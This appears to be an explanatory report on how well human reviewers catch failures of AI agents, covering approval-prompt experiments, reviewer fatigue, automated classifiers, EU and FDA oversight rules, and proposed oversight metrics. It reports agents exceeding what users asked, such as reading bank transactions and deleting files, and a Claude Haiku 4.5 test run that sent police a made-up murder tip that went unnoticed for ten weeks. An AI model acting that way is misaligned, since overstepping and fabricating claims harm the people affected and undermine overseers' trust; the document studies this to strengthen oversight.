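Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not clearly a mistake because many users might welcome it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%.

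*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used either the usual record of the agent's steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new display cut the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

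In the largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A classifier, a program that decides which commands to block, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic makes the classifier and was explaining why it had become the default, so the company had an interest in this result. The testers' own files were also not at risk. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

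The article also gives enough detail to calculate how much human review would add to the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers rejected 6 of these (5%). Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In practice, people might check each command more carefully if they saw only the few that a classifier could not label with confidence.

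These experiments differ in how often something went wrong, which may explain part of the gap between them.

| Experiment | How common the failures were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, group approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks had silent defects, and 2 had visible ones | 39% |
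| Anthropic | 1 command in a whole session | 14% |

The tasks and the people also differed, so the table can't show that rarity causes misses. If rarity does cause them, the higher figures are too optimistic for ordinary use, where a good AI system may fail much less often than one time in six.

### What helped people catch more

Feedback may help people fix silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of those checks revealed the defect, and participants interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

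Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds up, a company should choose reviewers for their skill at the work itself rather than their experience with the tool.

A recent failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, though Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency would predict it.

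Repeated approval seems to have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's test, people rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make the outcome worse, because routine requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need.

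However, cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 54% of these seven, no better than the people who had to approve everything. Another group set rules in advance and blocked only 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan assigned some of this last group without randomisation. The sessions were also short, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

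Automatic checks have the best results so far. Among real Claude Code sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to use and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sensible if they look harder at a few important changes than at a stream of routine prompts.

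Together, the experiments give fair support to the premise that worse conditions lower the catch rate. They also show that reviewers often don't use the extra time and tools that make text and code easier to check.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes several errors that the company found late. In one, an automated test sent Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, to randomly chosen web pages to invent and carry out example tasks. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police.

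ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted a false tip beginning "I may have information regarding this case". The model claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

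Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Little damage resulted, because the notification had gone to spam and nobody had investigated the tip.

Because no person had to approve the submission, this case is a better test of whether people can check AI work afterwards than of whether they can catch problems at an approval prompt. Anthropic had a record of what the model did and plenty of time to read it, but the record was of no use until somebody found the right entry. If the tip had reached detectives, finding it in the logs ten weeks later would not have recovered the time they had spent on it.

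The company responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is close to Leveson's approach, since it removes the hazard.

### How safety can rise while oversight weakens

A reliable AI system with poor oversight can do less harm than an unreliable one with good oversight. As with surgical robots, the harm depends on both how often the system fails and how many of those failures people catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each uncaught failure causes one harm. An older system fails once in 1,000 uses, and its reviewers catch 70% of the failures. A newer one fails once in 10,000 uses, and its reviewers catch 20%. Over 10,000 uses, the older system would cause an average of 3 harms and the newer one 0.8.

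| Per 100,000 uses | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures caught | 70 | 2 |
| Harms | 30 | 8 |

The newer system does about a quarter as much harm as the older one, although its reviewers catch a much smaller share of its failures, perhaps because its better reliability makes them complacent. Switching to it would still be a good decision.

The newer system's safety record is not proof of human oversight. Reviewers prevent only 2 of the 10 harms it would otherwise cause per 100,000 uses. Anyone who assumed that they still caught 70% would expect 3 harms rather than 8. The difference could become serious if an update or an unfamiliar task raised the failure rate back to one in 1,000. If reviewers still caught only 20%, there would be 80 harms per 100,000 uses, far more than the older system caused.

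A developer can support a claim of safety by counting harms. To support a claim of human oversight, the developer also needs to know how many failures occurred and how many of those a person stopped.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

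- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

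This list covers much of what the catch rate measures, from noticing a failure to having a response that works. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require the developer to measure one. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Time pressure is one of the conditions in which automation bias is most dangerous, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that hospitals want AI for analysing bone marrow partly because specialists are scarce and short of time.

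Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and they postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration;
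- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act's original list of such products included medical devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. General-purpose coding agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 will not cover many of the tools that researchers have tested most thoroughly.

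In August 2026, the US FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks in it whether AI agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they act in several steps without supervision, use external tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. The paper is not binding, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

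Under the approach in the paper, the FDA would evaluate the final product as people will use it, not just the AI model inside it (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A test of oversight would also have to include the user. Under its existing policy on clinical decision support software, the agency considers whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could review the AI system's sources, but they usually gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The ability to review the evidence is therefore not enough to show that a professional will catch an error.

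### What a developer should report

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, response quality and speed, mental workload and recovery, not just whether an approval button exists. A developer who claims that people oversee an AI system could reasonably report five things.

The developer can measure the catch rate on planted failures by inserting realistic but harmless errors into ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers stop. Reviewers should agree to this in advance without knowing when it will happen. As in a simulation with surgeons, the errors should be rare and include silent ones. The developer should report separate catch rates for silent and other errors, along with how much correct work the reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

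Measuring how often reviewers catch failures is far easier for AI than for surgery. To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 320 planted failures. If one in every 500 reviews contains a planted failure, that takes 160,000 reviews, which 1,000 people reviewing 40 actions a day each would finish in four days.

If a reviewer needs three minutes to notice a problem, an agent that takes ten actions a minute will have taken another 30 by then. For errors that people find only in the logs, the developer should report how many days it takes to find them and how much of the log anyone examines.

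The developer should measure the time from when someone notices a problem until the agent has actually stopped, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop or may have further actions waiting. The test should use the real controls while the system is busy.

Reviewers need a working fallback, which is a way to undo the damage and finish the job without the AI system. The developer should try restoring files from a backup, cancelling a payment, or having staff do the task by hand, and report how often this succeeds. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger, the developer should report what stops the system from taking them.

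**Performance after months of routine use.** None of these experiments with AI advice or agents followed people for months. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors get worse at working without AI within three months, though other explanations are plausible. A developer could repeat the planted failures with the same reviewers after one, six and twelve months. Some reviewers should not learn their results until the end, because feedback seems to make people better at catching errors and could hide a decline.
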